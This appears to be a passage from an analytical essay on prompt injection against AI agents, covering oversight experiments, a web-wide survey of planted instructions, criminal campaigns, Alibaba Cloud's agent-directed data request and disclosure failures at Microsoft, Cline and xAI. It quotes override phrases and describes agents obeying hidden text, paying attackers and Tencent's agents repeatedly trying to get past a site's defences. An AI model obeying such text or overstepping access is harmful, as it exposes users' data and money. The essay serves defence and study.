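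People generally did better supervising the agent than working alone. For example, 80% of supervisors avoided the ticked box, compared with 33% of people working alone. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their own table shows better results in ten, equal results in four and worse results in two. Supervisors were also less likely to notice the manipulation. They reported noticing none 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone, and several admitted looking only at what the agent selected.

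Much of this success may be due to Operator rather than its supervisors. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided eleven of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors later avoided the manipulation at least 90% of the time in each of those eleven tasks, but only 25% to 82% of the time in the five where Operator had asked for help.

Each comparison had only about eleven people, so differences in any one task could easily be due to chance. Participants also watched recordings of Operator, which they could pause or skip but not steer, and they used invented personal details, so someone spending their own money might be more careful.

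### Whom people blame

When a person and a machine both make a mistake, observers may be too easy on the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical accidents in which a car controlled jointly by two drivers killed a pedestrian. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. But if a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

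If people judge hijacked assistants as they judged the cars, a user who approves a bad payment will end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. This is a guess, because the experiment was about driving, and reactions to a short story may not predict how a bank treats a real customer. The experiment also measured only whom people blame, and they may blame the wrong party.

The principle that ought implies can is a better guide to who deserves blame. A user who approved a normal-looking request and had no way to check it did nothing wrong. If the request plainly named a payee the user had never heard of, the user shares some of the blame, but so does the company, especially if it had already sent the user 50 unnecessary approval requests that morning.

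### Whether oversight can be made to work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight now falls almost entirely to users, who have few means of doing it well. They also claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising an agent wears down the overseer's attention and skill. The falling detection rate in Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention, but none of the experiments described here followed people over the weeks or months needed to test the claim about skill.

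People may be able to oversee agents better than these experiments suggest, because many of the tasks gave them little help. Some of the results suggest that they can improve. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how they had done, although practice may explain part of the improvement. Users who reject 39% of an agent's plans are reading at least some of them, but they may be rejecting plans they dislike rather than spotting attacks.

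Better displays may help users less than they seem to. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed one that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve people used both this and an ordinary record of the agent's steps to judge whether its answers were correct. They caught wrong answers faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds rather than 271. But their overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. A company that measured only users' confidence would therefore have considered the new display a success.

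Asking for approval less often is more promising. Suppose that one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, and that it takes 20 seconds to read a request properly (both figures are invented). If the agent asks about every action, the user must read for about 56 hours for each dangerous request. If it asks only about the 1% of actions that could do serious harm, and the dangerous one is among them, the reading takes 33 minutes, which is a reasonable amount to expect of a person. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend letting an agent act freely within set limits, grouping related actions for review, and requiring explicit verification before consequential ones. None of the experiments tested whether people catch more attacks when they get fewer requests, but the drop after 50 requests suggests that they would.

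If a hijacked model writes the approval request, the attacker may be able to influence what the user sees. Ordinary software could instead display the amount and the payee's name directly from the pending payment. The user would then only have to compare those details with what they had meant to pay, which is quick and needs no knowledge of AI. But this wouldn't have protected the customer in Blue41's demonstration, because no approval step comes between a false message and the person reading it.

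Organisations can do more to help their staff catch attacks than to help their customers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers train reviewers, give them breaks, rotate them between tasks and stop rewarding them for approving work quickly. An employer that does none of this can't fairly blame a tired reviewer for missing an attack. A bank can't require its customers to train or manage their workload, so it has less right to rely on their vigilance.

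Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, though they warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to rate workers. These tests would let a deployer measure whether human review works before counting it as a safeguard. If reviewers catch only one planted error in seven, the deployer should limit the agent's permissions as though nobody were checking.

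## Measurements of the web: who plants hidden instructions, and whether planting them can be justified

The importance of those limits on an agent depends partly on how often it meets planted instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for them. Website operators had planted most of the instructions they found, and many of these operators were trying to keep AI systems away. Organisations therefore plant instructions as well as fall victim to them, and some see doing so as self-defence.

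### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

The addresses came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made up about half of its October 2025 collection. Khodayari and colleagues compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, starting from known examples such as "ignore previous instructions" and swapping in other verbs and nouns. Software then searched every page for all the phrases at once.

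A tutorial on prompt injection contains the same words as an actual injection, so two reviewers checked the matches, often in groups of near-identical cases, and kept those that functioned as instructions to a machine. Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, they kept 12,075, on 9,676 pages. Two services that directly scan internet-connected computers supplied another 3,312 instances, bringing the total to 15,387 on 11,722 pages. Google ran a similar search and also got false matches from research papers and educational posts.

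The total is a minimum, because a keyword search finds only fairly blatant instructions. It misses instructions in other languages, in images or in unusual wording, as well as false statements that contain no command, like the restaurant's invented temperature. A site can also show planted text only to AI agents and give the archive a page without it. The search could not reach private material such as inboxes and bank records, so it could never have found a payment like the one Blue41 sent. In 99% of the instances, the text includes an instruction to the model to drop its current task, but that figure partly reflects the method, because many of the search phrases were versions of that instruction.

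About one page in 124,000 contained an instance. An agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would come across one roughly every four months, but agents don't choose pages at random, and attackers try to get agents to read their pages. Instances were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones, although job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even near the top of the popularity ranking.

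Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl instances. People posting on someone else's platform, for example a job advert, placed 17.6%, and commenters placed 1.8%. But one operator can repeat the same text on thousands of pages, so the shares differ when we count sites. Operators were the source on 179 of the 285 sites (63%) and commenters on 81 (28%). The 1.8% therefore understates how common it is for strangers to plant text on other people's sites. Operators may also be malicious, since a criminal who sets up a fake website is its operator.

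### What the planters wanted

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all the instances by apparent aim. Some instances had more than one aim, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Instances | Sites | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain phrase in the reply |
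| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Treat this page as the authority on its subject |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system's instructions |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |

They class disruption as offensive, and protection and bot detection as defensive, but the same text can be both. The most common instruction, to return random numbers, also appears at the top of a notice telling AI companies that by training on the site they give up their own intellectual property. Scrapers, the programs that copy pages in bulk, are the main target overall. Much of the disruption is therefore probably resistance to scraping, though some is mischief, such as an instruction to print "cabbage" five million times.

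About 87% of the instances were invisible to an ordinary visitor. Roughly half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page, usually in an invented field called X-AI. Others used tiny text or text the same colour as the background.

### How often models obeyed

To test the effect of these texts, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different ones at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials.

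Small models followed the planted instructions in 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, without its formatting code. Across all 13 models, the rate was 3.9% with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, and 0.2% with the server's complete response.

The page's structure can help a model because it shows that a passage was hidden, whereas in plain text a hidden sentence looks like any other. But some of the apparent improvement comes from trials that ended in errors. The code and the complete responses were too long for some models, which caused errors in 20.3% and 25.8% of those trials, respectively. Snapshots are better evidence that structure protects models, since only 3.5% of those trials ended in errors, although a snapshot may leave out some of the hidden text. In six trials, a model pointed out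 the planted instruction and obeyed it anyway.

These rates are for texts that nobody had tuned to the models, so they don't conflict with the much higher rates that adaptive attacks achieve in the laboratory. The trials also tested only summaries, not what an agent with tools would have done next.

Even so, the small rates add up for a popular product. If 10,000 agents each read 1,000 random pages a day as plain text, together they would encounter about 80 planted instructions a day and follow about three. Most of those three would only spoil a summary. An integrator can easily reduce the risk by giving the model only the text that a human visitor would see. It is hard to think of a good reason not to do this, although it wouldn't stop an attack in visible text, such as one in a payment reference.

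### Criminal use in 2026

In the spring of 2026, these searches found little sign of organised crime. SecurityWeek reports that Google found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search engine optimisation and helpful guidance, along with some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's researchers as seeing few advanced attacks, which suggested to them that attackers hadn't yet used published techniques at scale. But Google also found that malicious instances had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Khodayari and colleagues. In May the security firm Darktrace knew of only a handful of confirmed victims, according to its *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026).

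By July there were attacks designed to make money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In one, criminals built a page that looked like software documentation and pushed it up the search results. In hidden text, they told any agent working on a coding task that it had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to pay in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tried the page on its own test agent with 26 different models, and four made the payment.

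In the other campaign, a fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency, carried hidden text telling agents to treat it as the real site. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the copy as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model did when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site. This result is useful to deployers because an application can keep a list of the genuine addresses of the banks and exchanges it deals with.

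Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed criminal forums are also developing and advertising tools for planting hidden instructions, and it expects attacks through calendar invitations and online adverts. An advert doesn't prove that the product works, and Zscaler, Proofpoint and Darktrace all sell security products, which gives them a reason to emphasise the threat. Few victims are known so far, but a deployer that judged the danger remote in the spring has reason to look again, since an attacker no longer needs the skill to write the instructions.

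### When planting might be justified

A thief who plants instructions to steal money clearly does wrong. Others who plant instructions can offer some justification, and its strength depends on whether they deceive anyone, whether the harm they cause is proportionate to what they are trying to prevent, who suffers that harm, and whether they could have achieved the same result openly.

Even if deceiving a language model can't wrong the model, it can wrong the people who rely on what it tells them. But some text that visitors don't see deceives nobody. Many sites, for example, have a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Human visitors rarely see it, but it is there for whoever runs the crawler to read. An applicant who puts white text in a CV, by contrast, is relying on the recruiter not to see it.

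In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its principle is incompatible with being made public. Applying this test to every detail would rule out undercover inspections and surprise audits. The test is more plausible if it requires only that whoever plants the instruction could defend the general practice in public, while keeping the exact wording private. A website could announce that it uses hidden text to detect bots and still catch many of them, but an applicant who announced that their CV contained hidden text to raise their score would gain nothing from it.

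### Site owners and scrapers

Site owners who resist scrapers have the strongest case for planting hidden instructions. They pay to produce and host their pages, and a scraper may copy everything without sending them any readers. They can openly ask scrapers to stay away through robots.txt, but AI agents don't consistently respect such requests. They can also block suspicious visitors or require everyone to log in, which is a nuisance for human readers.

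Site owners who hide instructions for AI agents are responding to a real problem. *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (Amir, 2026) reports that the Chinese technology company Tencent admitted that AI agents it was testing had tried more than 2,600 times in 11 days to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service. The agents were trying to find out which gate people use at a zoo. Researchers hid a message for the agents, and the agents replied. A message that only asks a persistent visitor to identify itself does little harm, and the site's operator may have no easier way to find out what the visitor is.

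Self-protection doesn't justify every measure, however. In the English case *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), a man whose valuable tulips had been stolen set a spring gun in his walled garden without posting a warning. It badly wounded a young man who climbed in to recover a neighbour's stray peahen, and the court held the tulip grower liable. Part of the problem with a spring gun is that it fires at anyone who trips it, not only thieves.

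Planted text has the same defect. Khodayari and colleagues found 157 instances that contained commands, including some to delete files or database tables. An agent that obeyed one might belong to a scraping company, but it might equally belong to a student who wants a summary or a blind person who uses an assistant to read web pages. Whoever owns the agent, destroying their files is far out of proportion to an unwanted visit.

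Random numbers are more like a locked gate, since the visitor leaves with nothing but isn't otherwise much worse off. But they still leave the student wondering what went wrong. It would be better to have the assistant tell its user that the site doesn't allow AI systems to summarise its pages. If the model obeys, this protects the content just as well, and the user knows to read the page themselves. A plain notice saying "do not train on this" is better still, because it doesn't try to take control of anything.

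### Hidden text in CVs and academic papers

Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instances of instructions promoting job candidates, on 40 pages. One candidate's page contained instructions for AI systems to ignore their ranking rules, give the candidate ten out of ten in every category and take five points off everyone else. Applicants usually send their CVs to employers privately, so these counts don't measure how common the practice is.

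Applicants can also claim to be protecting themselves. The employer has chosen to let software read their applications, the software may reject them for no good reason, and they may never find out why. Some employers plant text too. One job advert told AI assistants to start any application they wrote with "I AM A BOT", and asked humans to ignore the instruction.

But the employer's text only reveals how someone wrote the application, whereas the candidate's text is meant to decide who gets the job. The harm falls mainly on the other applicants, who had no say in how the employer screens CVs and may have been treated just as unfairly. An applicant could openly ask for a person to read their CV, but the employer might ignore the request, which makes the temptation to hide text easier to understand. Someone who hides a list of skills they really have does much less harm than someone who lowers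 their rivals' scores, but both are being dishonest with the recruiter.

Academics have used the same trick on reviewers. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that it had found hidden instructions to AI systems, such as "give a positive review only", in 17 preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review). The instructions were in white or tiny print, and the papers' lead authors came from 14 institutions. A professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, who had co-written one of the papers, defended the hidden text as a counter to lazy reviewers who use AI.

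The professor has a point, because a reviewer who secretly gives a paper to a chatbot against the rules wrongs its authors, who can rarely prove it. But the authors could have exposed such a reviewer by hiding an instruction to use an odd phrase in the review. An instruction to praise the paper doesn't expose the reviewer, and it lets the authors benefit from the misconduct they complain about. This harms other authors competing for the same places and readers who trust the journal or conference.

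The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning drew much the same distinction in 2025, treating hidden text meant to obtain a favourable review as misconduct but accepting hidden text meant to detect whether reviewers were using AI. They compared seeking a favourable review this way to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer should refuse it. This seems right, and it applies to job applications as well. It can be fair for someone who has been treated badly to find out whether a machine is secretly being used, but not to take over the decision.

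### Planted recommendations

Companies that plant text to make assistants recommend them have the weakest justification. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,040 instances that promoted content or products, including an instruction for AI systems to write a positive review of an Excel tutorial. Another instruction, on 540 pages of a single site, was to trust no other source on the subject.

Some firms also manipulate what models say without using commands. Sina's *让AI提到你”成了一门新生意，AI信源治理成新课题* (2026), a Chinese news report on the new business of getting AI to mention a client, describes firms that publish promotional articles in bulk, make up reviews and invent experts for models to pick up. This is ordinary deception aimed at models, and a search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would miss it.

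Marketers can fairly defend setting out true information about a product so that software can read it easily, since companies have always arranged their pages to suit search engines. That defence doesn't cover fake reviews or instructions to distrust competitors. These companies can't claim self-defence, because nobody has attacked them, and they could pay for labelled advertising instead. A company may fear losing customers to rivals that plant text, but that is a reason to want a ban that applies to everyone.

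The person harmed is usually the user, who asked for advice and unknowingly got an advert. How much this matters depends on the product. Someone who picks a slightly worse Excel tutorial loses an hour, but someone who picks a bad clinic may be harmed much more seriously.

If an organisation's marketing department plants hidden instructions for other people's assistants, the organisation can hardly say it didn't know that strangers could do the same to the assistant it offers its customers.

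### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

In early December 2026, a large cloud provider turned out to be planting instructions for its own customers' agents. A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX was using an AI agent to look up cloud resources through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, a program that people or agents control by typing commands. After about an hour of normal use, requests to the provider's computing, database, billing and identity services began to fail.

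The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes what came back. In place of the normal answer, some requests returned 7,153 bytes of English text written for the agent. The text claimed to come from an "analysis proxy" and told the agent to send:

- the computer's login name and the email address the developer used for code;
- its public IP address and, where relevant, details of the cloud server it was running on;
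- the agent's name and model;
- the address of the project's code repository;
- the agent's task, its instructions and limits, and the tools it could use.

The text told the agent to send all this to an address on Alibaba's own domain. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, the text said the request would otherwise be refused, and offered a code that would let further requests through. The developer sent nothing. There is no evidence that any other agent sent data, but the company hasn't said whether it received any.

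The developer checked whether someone else could have inserted the text. A separate program, which verified that the server had a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain, got the same response. The response also appeared outside the official tool, but only when the request carried the exact text the tool uses to identify itself. When the developer changed that text slightly, the server returned ordinary errors. These checks suggest that the inserted text came from Alibaba's own service, but they come from one person's machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

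Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it was responsible in a statement on the social network Weibo on 2 December. It said that frequent requests from a user's agent had triggered a security rule, which blocked them and returned a prompt asking about the environment the task was running in. The purpose was to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from normal use, and the company said it would use the information only for security. It promised to trigger such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts.

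If a high rate of requests was the cause, this account doesn't explain why the developer could get the text with a single request. The company may have flagged the developer's account or computer after the earlier hour of heavy use, but nobody outside the company knows. The number of other customers who received the text is also unclear, as is whether the change is complete. The promise to stop using prompts doesn't rule out collecting the same details another way.

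Alibaba had a legitimate aim. A cloud provider has to deal with stolen accounts and runaway programs, and it may slow or block a customer's requests while it investigates. If Alibaba had used the text only to check whether an AI agent was making the requests, the text would have been much like the bot tests on other websites.

The request went far beyond that. The agent's name might help the provider sort traffic, but it is hard to see why the provider needed the address of a code repository or the agent's full instructions. These could include confidential information about the developer's employer or clients, who had no part in the dispute. A list of the agent's instructions and tools would also help anyone who obtained it design a better attack.

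Alibaba also had an obvious open alternative. Looking up a customer's databases and bills normally requires an account, so the company could have returned an ordinary error and asked the account holder to explain the traffic. That would have let a person decide what to disclose. Instead, Alibaba put the request to the customer's agent, which might have complied without the customer knowing. The company's security purpose makes this less bad than theft, but customers had more reason to trust Alibaba than a stranger's website, and it took advantage of that trust.

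The case also shows why a deployer can't protect an agent just by limiting it to reputable sources. This text came from a genuine supplier, through its official tool and over a secure connection. A customer can reasonably rely on a cloud provider for information about the state of its databases, but the provider has no authority to tell the customer's agent to hand over an email address. An agent that can send data only to addresses its deployer has approved for that purpose would be much safer, whoever wrote the request.

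## Documented incidents: harm to users, and the duties to warn, disclose and repair

Alibaba Cloud's text reached at least one customer's agent, but nobody has shown that it obtained anyone's data. News reports often fail to distinguish such cases from proven losses. A flaw that researchers have demonstrated is different from an attack tried on real targets, and both are different from confirmed harm to people who can be identified or at least counted. A demonstration obliges a deployer to act, but it doesn't show that any customer has lost anything.

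### How much harm has been confirmed

The bunq case was one of many demonstrations. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team found that any other extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's browser assistant read the user's email and documents. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, tested nine commercial agents, with 30 trials each, using planted instructions that took effect only later in the conversation. The attacks succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, depending on the product, compared with at most 3% for a plain command.

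Attacks on real targets are rarer, though Zscaler's two campaigns qualify, as does the compromise of the coding tool Cline in February 2026.

Evidence of confirmed harm from prompt injection has remained thin since Darktrace's count in May 2026. As of December, there are very few public cases in which a countable group of people lost money or private data because an assistant followed planted instructions. Such attacks may be rare because criminals have easier ways to steal. But the count would also be low if attacks were common and went unnoticed, which could easily happen where deployers keep no records that would reveal them.

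Lists of incidents can make the evidence look stronger than it is. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), classes a flaw in the chatbot Grok as directly linked to harm. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* more accurately calls the same case a controlled proof of concept. The researchers used their own test account, so counting the monitor's entries as victims would overstate the number of people harmed.

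The evidence of harm from ordinary leaks at the companies that run AI models is much better. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) confirms that an intruder downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users and the chat histories of 18 agents. The intruder got in through a conventional software flaw, without any prompt injection. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at one supplier exposed some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking app. Many of the people in those conversations had probably never heard of the supplier.

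### Who knew what, and when

In January 2025, the security firm Aim reported a flaw, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and files. An outsider's email could make Copilot send out private data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, found related problems, and finished in May. Aim made the flaw public in June. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. Outsiders can't check that, but no victim has come forward.

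For about five months, Microsoft knew of a danger that its customers didn't know about. It used the time to fix the flaw, which is the usual justification for keeping quiet. The fix blocked one route of attack but left the underlying weakness in place. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports that in August 2026 researchers got Copilot to reveal a password from a user's inbox.

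Cline's case went worse. In December 2025, the company let an AI agent sort the bug reports that anyone could submit to its project. The researcher Adnan Khan found that a stranger could use a report to take over the agent and reach the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. Khan says he reported this privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times without an answer. He published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within about an hour.

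Cline then tried to revoke the exposed credentials but, according to its post-mortem, revoked the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used a still-valid credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed the tool also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they hadn't asked for. The altered version was downloaded about 4,000 times, although some of those downloads will have been by automated systems. OpenClaw isn't malicious, so the damage was probably small, but the attacker could have installed something much worse.

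Khan's and Cline's accounts agree on this sequence. Khan adds that another person found his test material in a public repository and used it against Cline. He also says that Cline's overnight builds were already failing suspiciously around the end of January. If he is right about the builds, the attacker may have been active before Khan published anything.

xAI, the company behind Grok, had an even longer warning. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* says that in 2024 xAI closed a report describing how planted text could leak users' messages. xAI's reason was that the leak had no practical impact, though three consenting users had reproduced it on the first try.

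On 3 June 2026, Adversa AI, a security firm, told xAI about a new attack with a similar effect. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), a user only had to ask Grok to summarise a web page prepared by the attacker. Grok then sent the attacker the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and everything the user had typed in that conversation. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a repair, and didn't answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa AI published its findings the next day.

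xAI's conduct is harder to defend than Microsoft's, even though Microsoft took longer to fix its flaw than Adversa AI waited before publishing. xAI's users remained exposed for eleven weeks, and during that time the company gave Adversa AI no sign of progress towards a fix.

### Two million marked prompts

An organisation can expose its users even if no stranger's text reaches its model, because the users' own words pass through other companies. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a field experiment by Dragos, an industrial security company, that tested what happens to those words on the way. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web link and decoy login credentials, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service. Each link and credential appeared in only one prompt, so any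 attempt to use one showed that someone had obtained that prompt's contents.

Dragos found that attackers were stealing data from three inference providers, companies that run models for others. None of the providers knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including some the provider had rejected before a model ran.

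Some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches carried a "zero data retention" setting, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing them. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) suggests that such a setting might not have helped in the largest breach either, because the thief may have copied requests as they arrived, before any storage rule could apply. This is an interpretation of the pattern, and nobody has confirmed the cause.

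Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, turned on logging and kept customers' prompts. One person, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. Prompts from customers who had never chosen this marketplace could also end up there, because another company had been quietly forwarding some of its traffic to it.

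Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention. This happened even when users went through an American host that resold the lab's models. Dragos's report did not name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified MiniMax as having exposed data that users had asked it not to keep.

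MiniMax gave a less alarming explanation on 24 November, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The company said a security system had extracted links from some requests, logged them and automatically visited some. It said it had found no sign that prompts or responses had otherwise reached third parties.

A link opened by a machine is weaker evidence than an attempt to use a stolen key. But one of Dragos's links turned up in a workplace chat 24 days after the prompt was sent, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos concluded that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. If the lab was MiniMax, the link could also have come from its security log. Even then, the company would still have kept part of a request that the customer had asked it not to keep. A private link can be the most sensitive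 part of a request, since it may open a document for anyone who has it.

Dragos sells security services, and its figures track only where its own prompts went, so they don't measure what share of ordinary traffic is stolen. Dragos infers that the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, and the inference is strong because the providers handled those requests alongside the decoys. A provider has given some confirmation. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Together AI's coding agent published a credential by mistake, and that an outsider used it to download samples of customers' prompts, including five of the decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

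A small law firm might tell clients that its assistant never stores their messages. It may have chosen the strictest setting available and believed the claim. But that setting is only an instruction to the next company in the chain, and Dragos found several hundred routes that included a system it couldn't identify. The firm can't control or even observe whether the messages are stored.

The firm could make a narrower promise, such as to remove clients' names before sending anything and to use a single named provider. It could buy directly from that provider, so that fewer companies can read each message, or run a model on its own computers if the work is sensitive enough to justify the expense. It could also plant decoys in its own traffic, as Dragos recommends. A firm that does none of this and still advertises confidentiality is misleading its clients, even if nobody steals a message.

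### What people lose

Loss of privacy is the most obvious harm in these cases. The conversation that Grok leaked in Adversa AI's demonstration contained a summary of someone's health, which was only an example, but people do tell chatbots such things. The harm is less obvious if a thief copies someone's messages and never reads them, but that person has at least lost the ability to decide who may know what the messages contain. They may also have to replace passwords and watch for fraud for months, whatever the thief does.

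Financial harm can follow quickly. Attackers tested some of Dragos's keys within hours and tried to run AI models with them, which a real customer would have had to pay for.

A hijacked assistant can also give bad advice. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes examples from the 2024 research in which planted text changed Grok's answers only for users with a certain name or location. In one, Grok replaced a German city with an American one for users in the United States. The same technique could change a drug dose or the address of a polling station. This would be hard for the victim to notice, because someone elsewhere who asked the same question would get the right answer.

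Lost trust is harder to count as a harm. Customers who stop trusting a privacy setting that didn't work are better informed than before, so the wrong was inviting their trust in the first place. But the loss of trust also hurts providers that did honour the setting, because customers can't tell them apart from the others.

People who never used the system may be the least protected. Notes in an app like Notion mention colleagues and clients, and a company that warns its account holders about a leak may not know who these people are. Compromised software can spread the harm further. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (*GitInject*, 2026) tested automated code-review agents of the kind Cline had used, including Cline's own, and found at least one serious attack that worked against each of the four suppliers. They point out that in open-source projects such an attack affects everyone who uses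 the resulting software. Most of those users do not know that an AI agent reviews the code.

### What an organisation owes after launch

Deployers and providers rely on outsiders to find out how their systems fail, so they should answer those who report problems. Security teams get many worthless reports, which excuses a slow reply but hardly five weeks of silence about the credentials used to publish software. Deployers and providers also need a channel for reports that fit no category. Adversa AI never told Google that a version of its technique worked on Gemini, because there it was a jailbreak, which Google's programme excludes. That exclusion is reasonable when users can harm only themselves, but in this case it kept Google from hearing about a technique that could steal data from Grok's users.

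The duty to warn users is strongest when they can do something about the danger. A Korean news report, *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026), describes an email from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many inference providers, warning users that third parties might have read prompts they had sent to MiniMax's models and advising them to replace their keys. The warning was useful because a stolen key stops working once it is replaced. Similarly, xAI could have told users in June not to have Grok summarise unfamiliar pages in a conversation that contained anything private. That warning wouldn't have shown attackers how to carry out the attack.

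OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that the company removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (providers' entry points for particular models). OpenRouter notified all potentially affected customers but didn't name the three providers. Naming them might discourage other providers from cooperating with an investigation, but people who use the three without going through OpenRouter still don't know that they should change their passwords.

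Suspending a feature protects even users who never read warnings. Cline switched off its agent within an hour of the flaw becoming public, so it could presumably have done the same in January. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports a similar case with Grok's coding tool, which had been uploading far more of customers' code than it needed. The uploads appeared to stop shortly after a researcher published this in July, without users installing anything.

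A company needn't withdraw a product whenever someone demonstrates a flaw, since most assistants have such flaws. It has a much stronger reason to disable a dangerous feature when the attack is easy to copy, the possible loss is serious and the rest of the product can work without that feature. Grok seems to have met all three conditions, as it could have kept summarising pages with limits on opening the addresses they supplied.

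An organisation needs records to work out what happened in an incident, but those records can add to the harm. Two of NEAR AI's customers had their keys exposed in logs, and the prompts stolen from Together AI were samples that it had collected for software testing. Adversa AI recommends keeping a full trace of every action an agent takes, including the data involved, but anyone who stole the trace would then have that data. The duty to explain an incident therefore conflicts with the duty of confidentiality. A sensible compromise is to record which sources the agent read, which tools it used and where it sent data, while leaving out the content or deleting it after a short time. The deployer could then identify the people affected without keeping a second copy of their secrets.

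An organisation should also repair what damage it can. A customer who has to replace fifty keys because a supplier ignored a warning has lost a day's work, and it is fair for the supplier to pay for that and for any bills a thief ran up. Deleting data helps less than companies sometimes suggest. SpaceXAI, as Grok's developer was called by then, promised to delete everything its coding tool had uploaded, but Axios notes that developers might still have to replace any credentials in their code.

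### Publishing a flaw that nobody can fully fix

Security researchers usually tell the company first and give it time to fix the flaw. The best-known version of this practice is the 90-day limit used by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws. The practice assumes that a fix is possible. With prompt injection, a company can often block only the specific route a researcher reported, as Microsoft did, so a researcher who waited for a complete fix might never publish.

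The case for delay is that publication can teach criminals an attack while users still have no defence. Ordinary users can't repair Grok, and many won't hear of the flaw, but criminals who follow security news will. The Cline incident is an example, if Khan is right that the attacker worked from his test material. Researchers should keep such material private even if they plan to publish their findings.

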